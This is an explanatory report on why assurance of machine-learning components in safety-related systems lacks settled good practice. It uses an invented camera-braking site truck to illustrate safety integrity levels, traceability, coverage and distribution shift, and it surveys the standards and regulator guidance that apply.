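# Assuring machine-learning systems when good practice is not settled

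## What assurance and good practice mean

Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades with railway signals, aircraft controls and chemical plants. For most of this work they rely on standards, in which a profession writes down what it accepts as adequate. Machine learning (ML), which fits software behaviour to data, is now entering the same kinds of systems. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the older discipline of functional safety, and a few of the terms have different meanings for people who build models.

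### Safety-related systems

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses water on a staircase as an example. The water is the hazard, and the risk is the chance that somebody slips on it, combined with how bad the fall would be.

A safety-related system is everything, including hardware, software and human elements, needed to carry out a function whose failure would significantly raise the risk to people or the environment. *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* (2025), from the automation company Omron, takes this definition from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Such a system may stand alone, like a fire detector, or be part of other equipment, like the speed control of a machine tool.

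iTeh Standards' *IEC TR 61508-0:2005* uses the common example of a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that prevents the blade from running while the cover is open. Two requirements apply to the interlock. The safety function specifies what it must do, and safety integrity concerns how likely it is to do so when needed.

*Reliability of Safety Systems*, by the Norwegian reliability engineer Rausand, divides most safety systems into detectors, a logic solver (often a computer) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. A system can go wrong by failing to act when it should or by acting when it shouldn't. A failure that could leave the system unable to perform its function is called a dangerous failure. Rausand also separates random hardware failures, which come from ageing and stress, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a wrong specification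 or a programming error. Replacing a worn part fixes a random hardware failure, but only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes a systematic one.

### An invented site vehicle

The following example and its figures are invented. A small electric truck carries goods around an industrial site at up to 15 km/h, on roadways that workers also cross on foot. A driver on board steers and has an ordinary brake pedal. A forward-facing camera feeds an ML model that detects people. When the model detects a person in the truck's path, a controller applies the brakes without waiting for the driver.

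The hazard is a truck moving among people on foot, and the harm is a person being struck. The safety function is to stop the truck before it reaches a person in its path. In Rausand's terms, the camera is the detector, the model and the controller are the logic, and the brake is the actuating item.

If the model misses a person, the controller receives no report and sends no braking command, so the truck keeps its speed. Diagnostics that look for broken parts don't detect the miss, because nothing has broken. The driver is then the only protection, and a driver who relies on the automatic brake may be watching less closely than one who never had it. At 15 km/h the truck covers about four metres every second. A miss on a single camera frame may therefore matter little if the model finds the person on the next one, but a two-second miss can use up the whole stopping distance.

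The opposite error, braking for a person who is not there, also matters. It usually counts as a safe failure, but it can throw the driver forward or surprise whoever is driving behind. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) gives examples of both errors for a road-sign detector. A car can enter a junction at speed because the detector missed a stop sign, or stop abruptly on a motorway because it read a sign as applying to the wrong lane.

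### Training, testing and operation

An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. The invented truck needs one to recognise people, because a frame from an ordinary high-definition camera holds over six million numbers and no programmer can list which combinations of them show a person.

The usual way round this is supervised learning, which Paterson and colleagues set out as follows. Developers collect a training set of *n* pairs,

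T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ),

where each *x* is an input, here a camera frame, and each *y* is the correct answer, here boxes that a human annotator drew around the people in it. They assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that *y = f(x)*, and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far the answers of *h* lie from the labels, and training consists of adjusting the model's internal parameters until the loss is small.

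The aim of training is generalisation, meaning that *h* also works on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Developers test for this by running the finished model on labelled data that they kept out of training. A model can have a small loss on the training set because it has fitted the individual examples too closely, a fault known as overfitting, which developers can detect only with independent test data. For this reason, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body for engineers, recommends sufficient independence between the training and test data and suggests separate teams for development and testing.

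Unlike test data, live frames arrive without labels, so when the truck drives past an undetected person, nothing in the system records a miss. Conditions also change over time, which the IET calls drift, and its causes include seasonal change and sensor degradation. A test score therefore indicates performance at the site only to the extent that the site resembles the test data.

Online learning means that a model keeps learning while it is in use. The IET considers this inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because those standards require an impact assessment and new checks after any change before the system returns to service. The model in the invented truck learns offline. Its developers trained it, froze it and installed it, and it doesn't change until they release a new version.

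### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, now in its second edition (IEC, 2010), is the central standard in functional safety. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems in any industry. Standards for particular sectors are based on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade in IEC 61508 that fixes how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. There are four, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each has two numerical ranges, which Rausand tabulates:

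| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The first column of figures applies to functions that the plant uses no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as engineers run the proof test for hidden faults. An emergency shutdown valve, for example, may sit idle for years, so what matters is whether it will close when needed. The second column applies to functions in frequent or constant use, for which the failure rate is more useful.

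People walk in front of the hypothetical truck far more than once a year, so its automatic brake operates in high-demand mode. If the truck runs for 2,000 hours a year, the upper limit for SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, is one such failure in 100,000 hours, or 50 years of driving. The limit for SIL 2 is ten times stricter, at one in 500 years.

ML developers report results as detection rates, which must be converted to dangerous failures per hour before they can be compared with a SIL. Suppose that somebody steps into the truck's path once in every hour of driving, and that the model detects 99.9% of these people. It then has one dangerous failure per thousand hours of driving, or about one every six months, which is a hundred times the upper limit of SIL 1. This calculation leaves out the driver, who would catch many of the misses. A team could argue for credit on that account,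 but it could not base the argument on the detection rate alone.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. Engineers derive it from the hazard analysis, and the more risk the function has to remove, the higher the level. According to the IET, a SIL rests on a mapping from levels of risk to the methods and techniques that engineers judge adequate to control them. A team claiming SIL 2 for a piece of software therefore has to show how it developed the software, as well as how rarely the software fails.

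### Verification, validation and the safety case

In IEC 61508, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of its specific intended use. Engineers often shorten these to "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?"

The invented truck could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose its model is required to detect a standing adult at twenty metres in daylight. The model does this in the team's tests, so it meets its requirement and passes verification. But at the site, people crouch behind pallets to read labels, and the truck does not stop for them. Validation fails because the requirement did not cover crouching people.

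ML developers use "validation" differently, for the portion of the data on which they compare versions of a model and tune its settings. The IET calls this portion "verification data", which adds to the confusion. Neither usage has much to do with the definitions in IEC 61508, so a claim that a model "has passed validation" is unclear unless the speaker says which sense they mean.

Verification and validation produce evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by such evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. MOD's *Safety Case* gives almost the same definition, taken from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and adds that the argument should be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The practice grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of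 1988.

A safety case starts from a top claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. For the invented truck, the top claim might be that the truck is acceptably safe to drive on this site, in daylight, with a trained driver aboard. Claims about the brake's stopping distance, the model's detection of people and the driver's ability to take over would support the top claim, and test reports and analyses would support those claims. Paterson and colleagues stress that the arguments hold only in their stated context, so a site manager who puts the truck on the night shift in effect has no safety case for it.

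### How good practice saves work

Good practice is the set of methods that a profession or regulator accepts as adequate for controlling a kind of risk. It spares teams from having to argue most points of a safety case from scratch. British regulators define it more narrowly. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as those standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a duty-holder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Regulators therefore call it "relevant good practice", or RGP.

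British law generally requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in principle means weighing each possible precaution against its cost. HSE reports that its inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by comparing what a firm does with existing good practice. Where that practice fully covers the case, the legal duty still applies, but HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says the firm need not explicitly consider individual risk, cost or technical feasibility, because others have already done so.

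A manufacturer that fits a blade interlock according to a recognised standard need not calculate how many injuries it will prevent. It need only show that the standard suits the machine and that it has followed the standard. A manufacturer that prefers another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well. Where a technology is too new to have any relevant good practice, HSE expects firms to follow existing practice as far as it goes, then return to first principles by asking what more they could do and whether the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

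HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", its term for a level of control above the legal minimum. A stricter measure does not become good practice for everyone just because a few ambitious firms adopt it. HSE also requires good practice to have a clear scope, so it may cover some parts of the invented truck and not others. Conventional standards exist for equipment like the brake, wiring and controller, but in 2024 the IET found no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for components like the truck's camera model.

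### Who agreed to a document, and what force it has

Teams looking for guidance on ML find plenty of documents. Many look alike, with numbered clauses, a committee's name on the cover and a confident tone, but they differ in who endorses them.

| Document | Who agreed to it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A legislature, or ministers under its authority | Binding |
| Consensus standard | National delegations and experts in a standards body | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract calls for it |
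| Technical report | A committee of a standards body | None as a requirement; it informs |
| Regulator guidance | The regulator, often after consultation | Shows how the regulator will judge; some codes have special legal status |
| Research method | Its authors and, where published in a journal, its reviewers | Only what its argument and evidence can earn |

The differences within a row can matter as much as those between rows. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, issues several kinds of document besides full International Standards. It publishes a Technical Specification for use and comment when work is still under development or when immediate agreement on a standard is not possible. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and lasts six years at most. A Technical Report may describe the state of the art in a field but specifies no requirements,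 so a team cannot comply with one as it can with IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 report on AI and functional safety, is a Technical Report.

Guidance from regulators also varies in legal status. Under British law, a firm that is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice will lose unless it can show that it complied with the law some other way. Ordinary HSE guidance lacks that status, though HSE still counts it as a source of good practice. HSE *may* also recognise international standards and guidance from professional institutions. The IET's guidance belongs to this last group, and the IET warns that following it alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

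A research method can be the most detailed guidance a team has and still have the least formal standing. The York group's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), takes developers stage by stage through building a safety case for an ML component, which few official documents attempt. Paterson and colleagues report that it has supported industry guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. But no regulator has to accept a safety case because it follows AMLAS, and a team that uses the method must be ready to explain why it suits their system.

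## Why there is no settled practice

Engineers who build conventional safety-related software write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and check at each step that they have not lost or added anything. Then they test the code against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, both codify versions of this process. Several of these steps do not work for machine learning. The people who would have to agree on a replacement have few deployments to learn from, and they come from professions with different ideas of what counts as evidence.

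### No complete specification

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the usual definition of functional correctness: if the initial conditions ψ hold and the system S runs, S must finish in a state where the requirements φ hold. Goodloe uses "actionable specification" for requirements precise enough to serve as φ. Such a specification also defines wrong behaviour, so a tester can work out the right answer for any input and compare the system's output with it.

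The specification for the invented truck's controller can require it to command full braking within, say, 50 milliseconds whenever the model reports a person within stopping distance. The camera model has only the instruction to detect people, and nobody can write a formal specification φ for "this frame contains a person". It isn't even clear what the instruction covers. A pair of legs behind a pallet should presumably count, and a photograph on a safety poster should not, but somebody has to think of these cases first.

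More careful drafting would not close the gap. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), argues that if developers could state the right output for every input, they could probably program the function without ML. In practice the training data become the specification, and they may not match what the developers meant. If everyone in the truck's training pictures wears a high-visibility vest, the model may have learned to detect vests instead of people. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of how to build ML safely into physical systems, treats this "shortcut learning" as a pervasive risk. Test pictures from the same site would contain the same vests, so a good test score would not expose the problem.

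Researchers can specify a few properties of a neural network exactly. The best known is local robustness, which Goodloe writes as

∀x. ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀),

where N is the network, x₀ is a particular input and δ is a small distance. In words, no change to the frame smaller than δ alters the network's answer. Software tools can prove this for small networks. But a network that misses a crouching man, and goes on missing him however slightly the picture changes, satisfies the formula perfectly. Nor does the formula deal well with rain or dusk, since simple changes to pixels often cannot represent a change in the weather. The National Academies also point out that researchers benchmark these proof methods on collections of very small images, and put them "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models.

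### No trace from requirement to code

Under DO-178C and ISO 26262, developers should link each software requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to the tests that check it. With these links, a reviewer can find requirements that nobody implemented, or code that matches no requirement. After a failure, an engineer can follow the links to find and correct the fault.

Suppose the truck's team adds a requirement that the model detect crouching people. The developers can collect and label pictures of crouching people and retrain the model. Retraining slightly adjusts millions of parameters, and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement the new requirement. Adelard concludes that the ML component lacks both the usual derivation of detailed requirements and the tracing of those requirements into the implementation, so many of the checks that depend on them are impossible.

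This also blurs the distinction between random hardware failures and systematic ones. A frozen model normally gives the same answer when it receives the same frame again, so its failures are systematic in principle. But nobody can list the frames that will cause a miss, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. Established methods for modelling random failures don't fit well either, because many of them trace a system's failure to the failures of individual parts.

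### Code coverage without meaning

DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) testing for the most critical airborne software. The tests must use every entry and exit point in the code and produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within it. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. ISO 26262 recommends the same measure, most strongly at the strictest of its four automotive integrity levels.

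Suppose the truck's controller brakes if the model reports a person *and* either the person is within 12 metres or the truck is doing more than 10 km/h. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Person reported | Within 12 m | Over 10 km/h | Brakes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
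| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the model reports a person, tests 1 and 3 only in distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in speed. Coverage is useful because it shows which code the requirements-based tests leave unexercised. If there is any, either a test is missing or the programmer has written something that nobody asked for.

The code of a typical neural network has almost no decisions of this kind. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Processing a single camera frame runs practically every line and takes that one branch both ways thousands of times. The team could therefore report nearly complete coverage after one test, even if the weights were random and the model detected nobody.

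Researchers have proposed measuring coverage of the network's neurons instead, by choosing test inputs that activate all of them. Goodloe finds this coverage easy to achieve but not very meaningful. He concludes more broadly that without actionable specifications or good coverage measures, testing cannot show that an ML component performs its intended function and does nothing else.

### Failures that depend on the inputs

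Conventional programs also fail on some inputs and not others, so testers group inputs that a program handles in the same way and try a few from each group. Adelard doubts that this works for ML, because a model's output often varies too irregularly with its input for testers to interpolate safely. If the truck's model detects a worker at ten metres and at twelve, it will probably detect him at eleven, but the two results don't guarantee it.

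The failure rate also depends on how often each kind of input turns up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the truck's model misses one person in 2,000 in ordinary daylight and one in 40 in rain at dusk. If 2% of the encounters in the test data happen in rain at dusk, the overall miss rate is

0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.025 ≈ 0.001,

which gives a detection rate of 99.9%. In November the share of encounters in rain at dusk rises to 20%, and the miss rate becomes

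0.80 × 0.0005 + 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.0054.

With one encounter per hour, the truck goes from one miss in about 1,000 hours to one in about 185, even though nobody has changed the model and nothing in it has worn out.

The mathematics behind most ML assumes a single, unchanging distribution of inputs. The National Academies call this theory elegant but say that the algorithms built on it break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". A safety integrity level, by contrast, requires a rate of dangerous failure that holds in use. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A team can count misses in a test, but it has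 no agreed way to use that count to estimate the failure rate next winter.

### Retraining and old evidence

When engineers change conventional software, they work out which parts the change could affect, retest those parts and run a set of older tests to check that everything else still works, so most of the earlier evidence remains valid. Developers who retrain a model can't isolate the effects in this way. After the truck's developers add their pictures of crouching people, the model may start to miss someone carrying a ladder whom it used to detect. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect of such changes for any but the simplest models, and concludes that developers must repeat all the testing. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same test set, they risk fitting it to the test, which would make the results less useful as evidence.

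ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is less demanding. It reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear operators worked through mock safety cases for two ML applications. According to ONR, not every change requires complete revalidation, and developers should define a proportionate way of assessing the impact of each change. The two positions may be compatible, since ONR's changes include maintenance and shifts in the data as well as new versions of the model. But although the two documents appeared within weeks of each other, and the other one was written for ONR, neither gives a team an agreed rule for how much old evidence it may keep after retraining.

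### Too little shared experience

Good practice usually forms when many organisations try similar things, some of them fail, and the others hear about it. This has barely begun for ML in nuclear power. As of April 2026, ONR knew of only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Regulators are reluctant to accept a novel system without established practice, but practice can't become established until somebody uses the system.

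Surveys of practitioners are scarce and small. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, a 2025 survey of developers, 24% of 41 respondents, or about ten, said their system had gone through certification. They named NASA standards, a security configuration guide and internal company standards, and none mentioned IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262. On a separate question about verification and validation, 61% said they had checked robustness and 56% safety. The 44% who had not checked safety were not necessarily negligent, since some autonomous systems can hurt nobody. But the figures suggest that few of these developers have been through the kind of outside examination from which they would learn what an assessor accepts.

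Companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a paper on processor chips for cars, describes safety cases and fault-injection results as typically proprietary and commercially sensitive. In fault-injection tests, engineers cause faults on purpose to see how a system responds. The National Academies found few public data sets for safety-critical work, and those cover very few applications. They credit ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures, with spurring the development of deep learning. ONR warns that even a customer may struggle to get evidence, because intellectual property disputes can arise when an operator asks its supplier for proof that an ML component meets its requirements.

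ML methods may change before committees finish writing rules for them, even if the committees start before much experience exists. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition. Standards usually take less time to develop than regulations, but the National Academies consider neither process particularly rapid, especially when several countries have to agree. Adelard expects that any definition of good practice in ML development may go out of date very quickly.

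### Two professions

Safety engineers and ML developers learn to trust different kinds of evidence. An ML developer typically starts with an existing data set and tries to raise a model's accuracy on it. A safety engineer starts with the ways people could get hurt and asks what data would be needed to show that the model handles them. If a model's accuracy improves from 99.8% to 99.9%, its errors have halved, and an ML team would reasonably be pleased. A safety engineer would still want to know which people the model misses and whether they are all in the same situation, such as crouching behind pallets.

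The National Academies found that safely integrating ML into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both ML and safety engineering. ML researchers would have to take a broader view of the whole system, and safety engineers would have to accept what is distinctive about ML. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Gaulin's trade-press article on the study, describes a "critical gap" between ML's performance and what people would expect in a safety-critical system.

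*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study of 16 practitioners in nine organisations, shows a small sign of the same divide. The sample was deliberately weighted towards safety-critical perception and control, and nine of the 16 work on automotive and safety-critical AI. The listed roles include ML engineers, data architects, a product owner and a quality lead, but no safety engineer by that title. However, some of the listed "technical experts" may do safety engineering, and 16 people are too few to represent an industry.

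Some researchers propose licensing ML components the way authorities license pilots or drivers. The idea is attractive where ML takes over a human task with a well-documented set of skills. But as Goodloe points out, authorities don't only set exams. They also set minimum ages and often require a long apprenticeship, because they expect maturity and life experience to help people in situations that no exam covers. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model that interprets camera images.

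### Who says that consensus is missing

Accounts of the lack of consensus differ. The IET wrote in 2024 that "no such consensus is yet available" for the phases of the AI system lifecycle, because AI systems had been in real-world use for a relatively short time. Later that year CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC judged that AI was developing too fast for consensus standards specific to nuclear AI to arrive in the near future. The National Academies found in 2025 that guidance had progressed, but that new standards, regulations and testing methods were still needed across industries and within each one. In April 2026 ONR gave "a lack of recognised consensus on the appropriate methods of assurance" as an example of the uncertainty that AI may introduce.

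These four sources are not all independent of one another. ONR published the 2026 report and also signed the 2024 regulators' paper, and a former ONR inspector contributed to the IET's guidance. Nuclear regulators are also more cautious than most. The National Academies' study is the most useful check on the other sources, because it is American and covers many industries. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, funded the study, which might make a sceptic doubt its conclusions. Even so, they agree with those of a British engineering institution and three nuclear regulators, and the technical causes above would explain why.

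### Where existing standards are enough

For some systems, conventional methods are already mostly sufficient. This is clearest when ML replaces something engineers know how to build without it. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, which warns aircraft of possible collisions and tells them how to manoeuvre. Because engineers can already build such systems conventionally, they can write an actionable specification and use it to test an ML version or check its outputs in flight. A network that manages an aircraft's fuel with less computing power would be similar.

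Existing standards can also be enough when the safety claim depends on another component. If a conventional guard keeps an ML autopilot inside a fixed boundary, engineers can specify, build and assess the guard in the ordinary way, and the autopilot may behave oddly within the boundary without endangering anyone outside it. This works only if the guard can detect danger without relying on the autopilot. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check an aircraft's position against a boundary but not whether a classifier has correctly identified a bird.

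Systems whose output somebody can verify before acting on it are also easier to assure. ONR's project looked at ML that finds defects in X-ray images of welds and ML that helps sort nuclear waste. Both use supervised learning for a single task and do not learn in service. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is encouraging but limited, because the participants had little design information, the report is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR says the outcome for each system will depend on its detailed design and use. The National Academies similarly report that safety-critical industries have software processes considered adequate for some types of ML, though perhaps not for generative AI.

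The claim that a general consensus is close is harder to support, though there has been some progress towards one. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by Adelard, described methods for validating ML as still under development. In 2023 British regulators reported "limited established relevant good practice", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. By April 2026 ONR was calling good practice in the nuclear sector "emerging", though extensive use and regulatory scrutiny had yet to validate it. ONR also saw indications that suitable system designs might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

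Even an agreed development process would not settle how to assure an ML system. British nuclear regulators expect a computer-based safety system to be supported by both evidence of excellent development, usually through compliance with standards, and an independent assessment of the finished product. Adelard argues that compliance has limited value for most ML models, because the standard steps work by preventing faults or finding and removing them, which developers often cannot do with a trained model. Independent assessors must then rely mostly on testing the model from the outside, where they face the same difficulties with coverage and changing inputs.

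The invented truck is one of the hard cases because its model performs a perception task that nobody can fully specify, a miss can kill someone, and no person has time to verify each frame before the controller acts on it. A guard that detected people by some other means would help, such as a laser scanner that stops the truck for any solid object in its path. The scanner would also stop the truck for stray pallets, which might be why the site wanted a camera. But if the scanner were reliable enough, the safety case could rest on the scanner, which the team could assess by existing standards.

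## What standards bodies and regulators have published

In late 2026, official guidance covers ML in factories, cars, aircraft, medical devices and defence, but very little of it is binding. The two documents that most resemble conventional safety standards, one for industry in general and one for aviation, are still drafts. Most of the guidance recommends the same basic practices but leaves developers to work out how much evidence is enough.

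### Industrial systems

The invented truck belongs to the family of systems covered by IEC 61508, so the closest official document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as an Indian Standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

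TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It sorts these uses by how directly they affect safety. The truck's model belongs at the top level, A1, because the controller acts on its output automatically. A model that only helped diagnose faults in the braking system would be at A2. Levels B1 and B2 are for tools used during development. Level C is for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. Level D is for AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the function.

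The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods to cover what those standards don't. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. One component can contain technology from more than one class. The library code that runs the truck's network could be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 doesn't settle which, so the team would have to argue for Class II. At every level except D, the report allows only models that finish learning before they enter service.

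TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, the Technical Specification TS 22440, will. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for processes, methods and architectures, to be used alongside the applicable functional safety standards. According to BSI, the scope is unchanged and covers all types of AI, with specific details on ML. The series is not finished, and the comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, closed only in April 2026.

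The IET's guidance is also meant for use with IEC 61508. It organises an assurance case around ten "pillars", including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. The IET expects its advice to change as knowledge and consensus grow.

### Road vehicles

Car makers have more finished documents to work with. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called PAS 8800, is a Publicly Available Specification and therefore voluntary. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

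The vendor Jama Software explains in a set of slides (2025) how the documents fit together. Developers define the vehicle function under ISO 26262, then use that definition to specify the model's input space, the range of inputs it has to handle. The safety concept from ISO 26262 supplies safety requirements for the AI system. PAS 8800 then deals with "functional insufficiencies", systematic errors that come from the data, the design or the requirements. The truck's failure to stop for crouching people could come from any of these: the training set may contain no pictures of them, the network may be too small to recognise them, or nobody may have written a requirement that mentions them.

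The specification calls for substantial documented evidence. ISO's published contents list includes refined safety requirements, a refined definition of the input space, and metrics with thresholds. The clauses on requirements and design both end with a list of work products. The specification does not cover components that contain no AI model.

The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020 and had reached a third edition by 2023. The standard applies to autonomous products that operate without a human driver, so it would not cover the truck. It requires a safety case and lists at length the topics the case must address, but it prescribes no particular technology and sets no pass mark for performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) is a Technical Specification on the design, verification and validation of whole driving systems.

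### Aviation

The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee's 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives the target as 31 December 2026.

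The draft introduces the "ML constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure it as a single unit and use existing standards for the rest of the system. They set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level. The safety effect of a failure determines which development objectives apply and what evidence developers must produce.

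The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised models that do not adapt in use. Aviation grades functions by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Developers may not use the draft for functions above level C. The draft also excludes information security and human factors, but the working group is drafting separate reports on both. Another report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. Even after publication, ED-324 will be a voluntary standard until an aviation authority accepts it as a way to show compliance.

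The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also been writing guidance. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) sorted AI by its relationship with the human user. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems may act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

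In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe what the Concept Paper requires. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they have to meet these requirements themselves. Developers must document how they collected, prepared and checked their data. They must test the model on independent data sets that reflect operational conditions, and show that converting it to run on the onboard computer has not degraded it. They must also provide explanations for the engineers and certifiers who examine the model and for the people who use it. Initially, EASA will consider only models trained offline by supervised learning, and it will not consider ML items at levels A or B.

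The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA can apply its objectives to an individual project through special conditions. EASA has also started to turn the guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, which contains what it calls "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Its scope is therefore wider than ED-324's, and a developer of an unsupervised model could face EASA's specifications without an industry standard for meeting them.

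The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to start with particular applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a function at level D, the second lowest, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved Issue Paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions. This is a rare case of a regulator accepting a specific body of evidence for a neural network, but it shows little about what would be enough for a function like the truck's brake.

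### Medical devices, defence and the Safety Critical Systems Club

Medical device regulators have agreed on principles instead of a detailed method. The American, Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued an international version in 2025. Under these principles, data should represent the intended patients, training sets should be independent of test sets, and models should be tested under clinically relevant conditions and monitored after deployment. The principles are advisory and do not prescribe a set of documents. They allow models to continue learning in use if the manufacturer controls the risks of retraining.

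The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. This part is a directive that the ministry's own teams must follow, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts. It covers AI throughout its life and requires teams to deal with ethical risks as well as safety.

The autonomous systems working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published an early set of objectives in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019). The paper presents them as a "draft for discussion" and a first step towards recognised good practice. The objectives were developed from theory and had not been tried in practice. The club has since issued revised versions, but they remain advisory.

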